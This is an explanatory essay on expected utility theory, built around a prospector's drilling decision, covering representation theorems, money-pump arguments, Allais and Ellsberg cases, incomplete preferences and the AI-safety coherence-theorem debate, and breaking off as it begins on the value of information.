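# Expected-utility maximisation as the standard of rational agency, and whether true beliefs help agents reach their goals

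## What does it mean to say that a rational agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. An agent who follows it chooses the available act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent values the act's possible results, weighted by how probable each result is. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early version in 1738. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage extended it in 1954.

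The theory is normative, which means it concerns how agents should choose. An agent is anything that has preferences and can act on them, usually a person. People often violate the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that this makes the theory a poor predictor in many situations but leaves open whether people ought to follow it.

An agent's beliefs clearly affect expected utility, because in most real decisions the probabilities used to calculate it are the agent's own. It is much less clear that the truth of those beliefs matters.

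### A prospector's decision

A prospector with drilling rights to a plot of land can drill or walk away, and the plot either has oil under it or doesn't. Decision theorists lay out such a problem as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. The philosopher Thoma notes that this layout has been standard since Savage.

| | Oil | No oil |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | +100 | −50 |
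| Walk away | 0 | 0 |

The acts are the things she can do. The states are features of the world that she doesn't control but that affect how her act turns out. Each cell holds an outcome, which is what she ends up with (a producing well, a dry hole, or business as usual). The number in the cell is the outcome's utility, a measure of how much she prefers it to the others. She has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Her credence that there is oil is 0.3, so her credence that there is none is 0.7.

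The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all the states s, of her credence in s times the utility of doing A in s:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A, s)

This gives drilling an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = 30 − 35 = −5. Walking away has an expected utility of 0, so she should walk away. If her credence in oil were one third, the two acts would tie, and a higher credence would favour drilling.

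The calculation assumes that drilling has no bearing on whether the oil is there. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when an agent's act is evidence about the state of the world, but their formulas give the same result in a case like this one.

The utilities in the table measure preference, not money or pleasure. Bernoulli's own example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper can't, although the chances and sums are the same for both. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure, which still causes confusion, but decision theorists today usually mean only a measure of preference. The preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give her money to charity than spend it on dinners has a utility function on which the gift scores higher.

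### From preferences to numbers

So far we have assumed the numbers +100 and −50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from something more basic, an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries. The notation A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. The theorem needs four axioms.

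- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both). The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Her rankings never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then there is some probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. A middling option always matches some gamble between a better one and a worse one.
- Independence: for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≼ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.

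Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose A is death, B is the status quo and C is the status quo plus ten dollars. Continuity then implies that the agent would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. Many people say they wouldn't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that the same people would presumably cross a street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

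There is also a background assumption that only overall probabilities count, so that an even chance of an even chance of a prize is just a one-in-four chance of it. This leaves no room for enjoying the gamble as such. Philosophers and economists dispute the axioms, but the theorem that follows from them is not in dispute:

*An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that L ≼ M exactly when the expected utility of L is no greater than that of M.*

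The proof constructs u, and the prospector's three outcomes illustrate how. We assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, a producing well, and 0 to the worst, a dry hole. She then chooses between business as usual and a lottery that yields a well with probability p and a dry hole otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and declines it if p is close to 0. By continuity, there is a value of p at which she is indifferent. If that value is one third, business as usual has a utility of one third.

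A more complicated lottery gives her an even chance of business as usual and an even chance of a well. By independence, she can replace business as usual with the gamble she finds equally good. She then has a lottery over only wells and dry holes, in which the chance of a well is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = ⅔. Any lottery, over any number of outcomes, can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the axioms imply that she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. That chance is the expected utility of the original lottery, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility even if she has never heard of it.

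An agent's preferences come first, and the utility function u is a numerical summary of them. On this reading, to say that she maximises expected utility is to say that her preferences have a certain pattern. She need not do sums in her head, and utility is not a substance she is trying to collect.

Multiplying 1, ⅓ and 0 by 150 and subtracting 50 gives the original figures of +100, 0 and −50, so the two sets are the same scale in different units. On the scale from 0 to 1, drilling has an expected utility of 0.3 and walking away about 0.33, so walking away is still the better choice. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Only the size of the unit and the position of the zero are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists among the scales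 of this type. A utility of −50 therefore means only that an outcome is worse than one with a utility of 0, by half as much as an outcome with a utility of 100 is better, and not that it is bad in any absolute sense.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, because a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to settle a risky choice. If the +100 is changed to +200, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the expected utility of drilling becomes 25 and the advice is reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Two sets of utilities both rank being dry with free hands above being dry with an umbrella, and that above getting wet. On the first set, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. On the second, taking it has an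 expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is the better choice.

The unit and zero of each agent's utility scale are arbitrary, so one agent's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two prospectors may have identical preferences over every lottery even though one would be delighted by a producing well and the other would see it only as the least bad outcome.

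### Where the credences come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, so their lotteries have known chances, like a roulette wheel. The prospector's plot has no known chances. Statistics on nearby fields may help her, but she must still judge whether they are reliable and whether her plot resembles those fields. The 0.3 is her own opinion, and the 1944 theorem does not explain where such opinions come from or why they should obey the rules of probability.

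Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, had already sketched an answer in a 1926 paper that was published after his death. He proposed to derive degrees of belief from preferences too. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* reconstructs his method, it begins with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, such as that a certain coin lands heads. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral". The prospector, who much prefers wells to dry holes, can choose between a bet that gives her a well if heads and a dry hole if tails, and a bet with the prizes swapped. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

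Once one credence is fixed, even-chance gambles can be used to measure her utilities. If she finds something exactly as good as an even gamble between two outcomes, its utility is halfway between theirs. Her utilities can then be used to work out her other credences. Her walking away from the plot shows only that her credence in oil is at most one third. To find the exact value, suppose that she has signed a contract to drill and can buy her way out. If she is indifferent between drilling and an exit with a utility of −5, her credence in oil is the distance in utility from the dry hole to the exit, divided by the distance from the dry hole to the well: (−5 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 45/150 = 0.3.

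In 1954 Savage gave a full set of axioms and a proof. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and assumed that the agent has preferences over all such functions. He read beliefs directly off these preferences. For example, the prospector might choose between a prize if there is oil and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If she prefers to bet on red, she thinks red is more likely than oil. If she is indifferent when thirty of the hundred balls are red, and she thinks each ball is equally likely to be drawn, her credence in oil is again 0.3.

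Savage's result requires several conditions. How good an outcome is must not depend on which state it occurs in, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. His "sure-thing principle" plays the role of the independence axiom. It says that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states in comparing them. If her preferences satisfy all his axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

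To get so strong a result, Savage has to assume that the agent has a very large number of preferences. He counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, so the prospector must rank even the impossible "act" that produces a flowing well if and only if the plot is dry. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built a theory without such acts, but on his weaker assumptions the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer belief from choice alone have mostly stayed with Savage's theory. For philosophers who think that beliefs are something over and above preferences, it is not a serious problem that preferences fail to settle the probabilities.

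Ramsey and Savage both linked credence to its role in choice. Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, came to regard subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Savage, in a passage that Titelbaum quotes, asked readers to judge his notion of probability by what it contributed to the theory of decision. Neither view requires an agent's credences to match the world.

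### Success by the agent's own lights

The theory sets no standard for which goals an agent should have. A prospector who hopes to find the land barren, so that nobody will ever spoil it, assigns the highest utility to a dry hole, and she is as rational as the first prospector if she acts accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "a minimal account of rationality", which sets aside both what it is appropriate to want and what it is reasonable to believe. The remaining standard is how well an agent's choices serve her goals, which has to be judged in expectation, as she sees it at the time.

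Choosing rationally is different from doing well. Suppose a neighbour with the same credences and utilities as the prospector drills on the plot next door and strikes oil. The neighbour ends up at +100 and the prospector at 0. The neighbour was lucky but still chose badly, since by his own estimate the gamble was worth −5. If we judged choices by their results, we would have to call him the wiser of the two, and our standard would be no use to anyone who has to decide before the results are in.

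Luck tends to even out over many similar choices, but an agent who maximises expected utility can still do badly if her credences are wrong. If thirty plots in a hundred have oil, someone who drills them all gets 30 × 100 − 70 × 50 = −500, an average of −5 a plot, which matches the prospector's calculation. If fifty have oil, drilling them all brings 50 × 100 − 50 × 50 = 2,500, but the prospector, whose credence is still 0.3, walks away from each plot and gets nothing. She has nevertheless maximised expected utility a hundred times, because the expectation is calculated from her own credence, even though that credence is wrong.

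### Coherence without accuracy

She could not have found a warning in the axioms, as a more extreme case shows. A second prospector might have a plot of solid granite, with no oil in it. His credence that there is oil is 0.99, so for him drilling has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 98.5. He drills and loses 50, yet his preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, and they satisfy Savage's axioms as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

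The example generalises. If an agent ranks acts by expected utility, using any probability function over a rich enough set of states and any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes alike, the ranking will satisfy the axioms, however implausible the probabilities. This is because every axiom concerns how some of the agent's preferences fit with others, and none depends on which state is actual.

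The axioms ensure coherence, the internal consistency of preferences and credences, but not accuracy, the closeness of credences to the truth. An agent whose credence in oil is 0.8 and whose credence in no oil is 0.4 has made a mistake that anyone can spot without checking for oil, because the two should add up to 1. But one agent can be less coherent than another and still be more accurate. Suppose a third prospector, on the same granite, has a credence of 0.1 in oil and 0.8 in no oil. He is incoherent, but much nearer the truth than the prospector whose credence in oil is 0.99. If he weighs the outcomes by those credences, he gets 0.1 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −30, so he walks away and keeps his money.

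In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1931) distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency, which includes the laws of probability, from a "larger logic" of truth, which evaluates habits of forming beliefs by how often they lead to true ones. Strictly speaking, expected utility theory includes only the lesser logic.

Philosophers draw a related line between two kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals. Epistemic rationality is believing in proportion to the evidence. If a geologist's report on the granite is lying on the second prospector's desk and he has talked himself out of believing it, he fails epistemically, while his choice to drill is exactly what his beliefs and goals recommend. Someone who accepts the report and drills anyway, with the utilities in the table, has the opposite fault. (Evidence and truth can also part ways, because a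 careful report can be wrong. An agent who follows the evidence may still be inaccurate, though through no fault of reasoning.)

Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic and practical rationality are fundamentally separate. Susanna Rinard has defended the view that the justification for having beliefs of a certain kind is always practical. But James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences should obey the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy, however the agent uses them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes both positions, even philosophers who disagree about this treat whether to gather more evidence as a practical decision that depends on the expected utility of gathering it. Under standard assumptions, gathering free evidence never lowers expected utility.

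But an agent computes that expected utility, too, with the credences she already has. The table of the prospector's goals includes a producing well, a dry hole and business as usual, but not having been right. Any reason she has to want true beliefs about what lies under her land must therefore come from their effect on her chances of ending up with a well rather than a dry hole.

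## Why should an agent maximise expected utility, and what speaks against it?

Nothing so far gives the prospector a reason to maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she does so if and only if her preferences satisfy the four axioms, but she could reply that hers don't and that she is happy with them. Some defenders of the theory argue that maximising gives better results in the long run. Others argue that if she violates the axioms, her own preferences can lead her to pay for something she could have had for free.

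### The long run

Suppose she takes the same gamble repeatedly, and the trials are independent. By the laws of large numbers, the more often she takes it, the more likely her average gain is to be close to the gamble's expected utility. If each plot has a 0.3 chance of oil and an expected utility of −5, she still has a better than one-in-five chance of coming out ahead after drilling a hundred plots, but practically no chance after drilling ten thousand.

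This gives a casino a good reason to set its prices by expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it gives much less reason to someone choosing a career or a spouse, because people make such choices only a few times, with different possible outcomes each time. The trials may also depend on one another. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

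Good and bad luck tend to cancel over the many small gambles in a life, even when no two are alike. But some gambles are so large that nothing later could make up for a loss, and people most want advice on those. A prospector with one plot and enough money for one well needs an argument for maximising expected utility that applies to a single choice.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A woman takes sugar in her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The example comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Her preferences violate transitivity, and a café owner can profit from them:

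1. She has a cup with one lump. The owner offers her three lumps instead, for a penny, and she pays.
2. He offers her two lumps in place of three, for a penny, and she pays.
3. He offers her one lump in place of two, for a penny, and she pays.

She now has the cup she started with and three pennies less, and the owner can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Some circular preferences are less trivial than these. Warren Quinn described a man wired to a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each notch adds an electric shock too small to notice and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back. Each turn seems worth taking. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0. Each of his preferences looks reasonable on its own, so we need an argument to show that something is wrong with the set.

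The three-step pump needs improving because it only works on someone who considers one offer at a time. Suppose the coffee drinker knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. She sees that she would pay at step 3 to return to one lump. Accepting at step 2 would therefore leave her with one lump and three pennies down, while refusing would leave her with three lumps and one penny down, which she prefers. So she will refuse at step 2. Step 1 is then a choice between three lumps for a penny and one lump for nothing. She takes the three lumps and stops, with a cup she prefers to her original one. If she doesn't know what is coming, she may lose money, but then we can blame her ignorance rather than her preferences.

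Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers so that the fee comes first. She again starts with one lump, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. She can pay a penny and keep her one lump.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for two lumps, free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for three lumps, free.

At the third offer, she would take three lumps. So at the second offer, she is effectively choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. At the first offer, she is therefore effectively choosing between one lump less a penny and two lumps. She prefers one lump to two by more than a penny, so she pays. But if she had refused every offer, she would have kept her one lump without paying.

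This version needs few assumptions. The agent must be willing to pay some small amount for what she prefers. She must know the offers and expect to follow her preferences later, but she need not expect to choose well after a mistake, because the offers end with her first choice. What is rational for her at each offer must also depend only on what she can still get, not on what she has already turned down, an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

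Defenders of circular preferences usually attack separability. They say she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer she prefers three lumps to one, all things considered, so sticking to the plan means choosing against her preference. If the resolution changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants the three lumps, she has escaped the money pump by giving up her circular preferences. And if she values keeping to plans for its own sake, he asks why she should still care about a plan that no longer serves any purpose of hers.

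He claims that a person's circular preferences are faulty if in some possible situation they would lead her to pay knowingly for what she could keep for free, because whether she is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He doesn't claim that people with such preferences are likely to go broke. Dealers who exploit them are rare, and someone who can easily commit herself in advance has little to fear from them.

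### The Allais choices

The best-known objection to the theory concerns independence, the axiom that mixing the same third option into two others never changes which of the two is better. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. In the following version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
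| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune. Many of the same people choose D over C because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. Let x be the utility of $500 million, y that of $100 million and z that of nothing. Tickets 12–100 add the same amount to A as to B, and the same amount to C as to D, so they cancel when we subtract one expected utility from the other:

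EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11y − (0.10x + 0.01z)

EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.11y − (0.10x + 0.01z)

The two differences are identical, so an expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Since the unit and zero of the scale are arbitrary, we can set x at 100 and z at 0. Preferring A to B then requires valuing $100 million at more than 90.9, while preferring D to C requires valuing it at less. Saying that extra money matters less to the rich doesn't reconcile these preferences, because it would favour C over D as much as it favours A over B.

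Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, turned a variant of these choices into a money pump in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a switch can be set to either the certain million or the 90% gamble, and a coin toss decides whether you get what it is set to (tails) or nothing (heads). Before the toss, the first setting gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, and the second gives you a 45% chance of $5 million.

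The switch is set to the certain million. You pay a penny to move it to the gamble. The coin lands tails, and now you prefer the million, so you pay another penny to move it back. You are two pennies worse off than if you had never touched the switch.

Foresight protects you from this pump too, because if you know that you would move the switch back, you won't pay to move it in the first place. Gustafsson has a version that is harder to avoid, in which the switch starts on the gamble. Before the toss, a dealer offers to lock it there for a penny. If you decline and the coin lands tails, you may move the switch to the million for free, and you know that you would. Declining therefore gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, while paying gives you a 45% chance of $5 million, less a penny. You prefer the second, so you pay. But if you had declined the lock and then left the switch alone, you would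 have had the same 45% chance and been a penny better off however the coin landed.

Gustafsson needs a longer money pump and one more assumption for the original hundred-ticket choices. The assumption is that one gamble is worse than another if their outcomes can be paired so that both outcomes in each pair are equally probable and the first gamble's outcome is always a slightly worse version of the second's. Even a very cautious person can accept this.

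The argument relies more on separability here than in the coffee case. Separability requires that, once the coin has landed tails, you compare the million with the gamble as if there had never been a coin. Someone with Allais's preferences may object that leaving the switch alone was the plan she liked best before the toss, and that she has good reason to be a person who carries out such plans. Gustafsson replies, as before, that she would be choosing against what she now prefers. That reply has some force, but it is less decisive than against the coffee drinker, whose circular preferences left her with no best plan to keep to.

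### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example raises a problem for credences rather than utilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on white, but would rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are betting on the event they think likelier each time, the first preference implies a credence in white of less than one third, and the second implies a credence of more than one third. Savage's method of inferring credences from bets therefore gives contradictory results. These people seem to be avoiding unknown chances, which expected utility theory does not allow.

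### Mistake, misdescription, or too strict an axiom?

Savage thought that people who choose in these ways are making a mistake. The ticket table supports his view quite well. If you cover the last column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. The last column can't favour either option in a pair, because both options give the same prize there.

Others hold that the table leaves out a difference between two ways of getting nothing. Someone who turned down a certain $100 million and then drew ticket 11 would have nothing and would know that she had given up a fortune. Getting nothing from D is not so bad, because she was always likely to get nothing. Suppose $500 million has a utility of 100, $100 million has 90 and getting nothing usually has 0, but getting nothing after refusing a certain $100 million has −20. Then A has an expected utility of 90 and B 89.9,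 while C has 9.9 and D 10, so expected utility theory recommends the popular choices after all.

This defence may be too permissive. The philosopher John Broome worried that if we may redescribe outcomes freely, we can make any preferences fit the axioms. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. Regret might justify such a preference, but Yudkowsky doubts that a moment's feeling of certainty often does when millions of dollars are at stake.

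The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that the Allais preferences are rational and that independence is too strict. In her theory an agent has credences, utilities and also a risk function r, which determines how much weight she gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

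If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives an improvement with a 50% chance a weight of only a quarter. If nothing, $100 million and $500 million have utilities of 0, 50 and 100, then A scores 50 and B scores 0.99² × 50 + 0.10² × 50, which is about 49.5. C scores 0.11² × 50, or about 0.6, and D scores 0.10² × 100, which is 1. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C, and regret isn't needed to explain her choices.

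Buchak's theory has drawbacks. An agent who follows it should sometimes refuse free information, and one with Allais's preferences can still be exploited by Gustafsson's longer money pump unless she rejects separability. The theory also doesn't explain Ellsberg's pattern by itself, because when two bets have the same prizes, Buchak's agent takes the one she thinks is more likely to win, just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

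### Preferences with gaps

Both economists and philosophers have doubted completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries. Robert Aumann, writing in 1962, thought it perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require completeness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, adding $100 to the singer's job would make her prefer it to the astronaut's, since she prefers singing with the $100 to singing without it. The extra money doesn't change her preference, so she has what philosophers call a preferential gap. She could still choose, perhaps by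 tossing a coin, so the fact that people always end up choosing something doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

A popular compromise is that an agent's preferences needn't be complete as long as the agent could complete them without giving any up. Jane could do this by settling how much more she would want for one job than for the other. Quinn's man at the dial couldn't, because he would have to give up some of his preferences. But Jane's preferences can be completed in many ways, each with its own utility function, and nothing in them determines which function is hers.

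A dealer can try to pump Jane. She holds a singer's contract. He offers her an astronaut's contract for it, and then offers to swap that for a singer's contract worth $10 less. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and lose $10. But she may equally well refuse, and the dealer can't count on her. Gustafsson has a version that doesn't leave it to chance. As before, accepting an offer ends the dealing:

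1. She can pay $10 and keep the singer's contract.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $20 and keep it.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the astronaut's contract.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for an astronaut's contract worth $10 less, or keep it for nothing.

At the last offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing at step 3 therefore risks leaving her with a worse astronaut's contract, with no chance of anything she prefers to the good one, so she would accept. At step 2 she might or might not pay the $20. Refusing at step 1 therefore risks her paying $20, with no chance of anything she prefers to paying $10, so she pays $10 for a contract she already had.

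### Do coherent decisions imply consistent utilities?

Writers on AI safety have relied a good deal on these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Yudkowsky's essay makes the case with everyday examples. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then an orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples with nothing gained. This could not have happened if her trades had followed a consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges, and a set of consistent exchange rates is already something like a utility function. Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that converge on expected utility. He argues that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, one that some other strategy would have strictly improved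 on. He acknowledges that his demonstrations are not proofs, and refers readers to results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems cited to show that agents who don't maximise expected utility expose themselves to avoidable losses, and found none that shows this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Savage proved that agents who violate their axioms lose anything. "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences, not her preferences. For example, an agent with credence 0.8 that there is oil and 0.4 that there isn't will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is oil and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there isn't, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but he assumed that the agent's preferences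 are complete and transitive. An argument that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losses therefore needs a separate argument for completeness.

Thornley thinks that no money pump can provide one, because an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. With this rule Jane refuses all four offers. She turns down the good astronaut's contract at step 3, so she won't take the inferior one at step 4, and she keeps the singer's contract and pays nothing.

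The rule never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. The rule would go against her preferences only if she also preferred Y to Z. But then, since her strict preferences are transitive, she would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and she would not have turned X down if she had looked ahead.

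Gustafsson considers a policy much like this one and grants that, unlike the coffee drinker's resolution, it doesn't require anyone to choose against her preference. But he objects that departing from it wouldn't be irrational. At step 4 Jane has no preference between her two options, and the contract she turned down is no longer on offer. This objection matters for deciding what rationality requires, but much less for predicting what a capable agent will do, since an agent may follow a useful rule even if rationality doesn't require it.

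A critic replied to Thornley that at least one coherence theorem is easy to prove: an agent that can't be money-pumped by any sequence of trades must have non-circular preferences. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that this falls well short of showing that the agent has a utility function. By the end of the debate, they agreed on what the theorems establish and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had seriously misdescribed them.

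In his reply, *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth goes further and argues that incomplete preferences, which he had once defended, do lead to dominated strategies, because an agent that has them could commit itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones. Suppose Jane could swap her singer's contract for an astronaut's, and then swap that for a singer's contract with $100 added. If she trades only when she strictly prefers the offer, she refuses the first swap and never gets the $100. She loses out because she considers one offer at a time. If she looked ahead, she could plan to make both swaps while still having no preference between singing and space travel.

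In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposed a forward-looking rule of this kind. At each stage the agent considers the plans that are still open to it and acceptable by its preferences. He designed the rule so that the agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. A commenter on the paper objected that such an agent in effect fills in its missing preferences at the start. The objection is partly right, because if we watched Jane follow one plan through, we could often describe her choices with a complete ranking. But her preferences didn't determine which ranking, and in another problem she might act on a different one.

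Gaps in preferences also cause a problem that doesn't involve a dealer. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the singer's contract and which the astronaut's, and someone then adds $100 to the left envelope. However the coin landed, Jane has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Yet the left one gives her the same chances of each career, plus $100. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left envelope. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* contains an argument that if she instead only ever prefers an option that would do better in at least one possible outcome, her preferences will violate transitivity. An agent with complete preferences can take the left envelope for the extra $100, but anyone who rejects completeness has to explain how to handle such cases.

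### Does everything maximise something?

A different objection is that expected utility theory is too easy to satisfy. So far, outcomes have been things like a well, a contract or a cup of coffee. If an outcome is instead an entire history, including everything the agent did, then any policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy throughout, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is then certain of a utility of 1, whatever its credences.

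Even a stone can be described as maximising utility, if we say that it prefers lying still. So can the coffee drinker who pays three pennies to end up where she began, if we count "one lump after three trades" as a different outcome from "one lump and no trades" and say that she prefers it. The money pump then no longer shows a fault in her preferences, because it depended on her paying to return to the same outcome.

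To give the theory content, we have to restrict what counts as a difference between outcomes. Broome's restriction is one way to do this. Gustafsson similarly treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that the resulting theory is no longer purely formal, because it includes judgements about what an agent may reasonably care about. A more modest method is to decide in advance which features of the world the agent's goals concern, and then ask whether a single utility function over those features fits many different choices. With goals that concern only wells, dry holes and business as usual, the prospector would violate the theory if, for example, she drilled when her credence in oil was 0.3 and walked away when it was 0.5.

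Even when a utility function fits an agent's preferences well, it may not describe anything in the agent. Several philosophers have pointed out that if one pair of credences and utilities fits those preferences, so does a quite different account, on which the agent's credences break the laws of probability and it doesn't maximise expected utility. To ask whether an agent's beliefs are true, we need evidence of what it believes besides a formula that matches its choices.

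### Which axioms have good support

The case against circular preferences is the strongest of these arguments. It relies on none of the other axioms, and even Thornley, who rejects the larger conclusion, assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Full transitivity also covers indifference, and Gustafsson's arguments for that part assume completeness. The arguments for independence are similar. The switch pump shows, without assuming completeness, that an agent shouldn't reverse a preference when the same third thing is mixed into both options. The argument for the stronger form that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs does assume completeness. The arguments for both forms assume separability, which people with Allais's preferences have some reason to reject.

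For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson has only something close to a money pump. Someone who won't accept any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar would pay a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. This is not quite a money pump, because the agent gets a tiny reduction in risk for the fee.

Completeness is therefore the weakest point in the case for maximising expected utility. The money-pump argument for it fails against an agent that remembers which options it has turned down, and without completeness the arguments for the full versions of the other axioms fail too. An agent whose preferences are incomplete but never cyclic doesn't maximise expected utility, and nobody has shown that it must be worse off as a result.

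How much this matters depends on the agent's goals. Someone weighing a career in music against one in space may well have gaps in their preferences. The prospector can easily compare her only three outcomes, a well, a dry hole and business as usual, so the open question for her is whether to accept independence. If she does, her threshold for drilling stays at a credence of one third. If she sides with Buchak and has r(p) = p², the value of drilling is −50 + 150p², and she should wait until her credence is above about 0.58.

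## Why does more information usually help an agent?

Suppose the prospector accepts independence and maximises expected utility. Her credence that the plot contains oil is 0.3, so drilling has an expected utility of −5 and she is about to decide against it. A surveyor knows whether there is oil and offers to tell her for free.

She should listen. If there is oil, she will drill and get 100. If there is none, she will walk away, as she would have anyway, and get 0. Her expected utility before she hears the answer is therefore 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, compared with 0 if she decides without it. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus that of deciding without it, which here is 30.

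Real surveys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a seismic test gives a positive result on 80% of plots with oil and 10% of plots without it. The prospector's credences in the four possible combinations of oil and test result are as follows.

| | Oil | No oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
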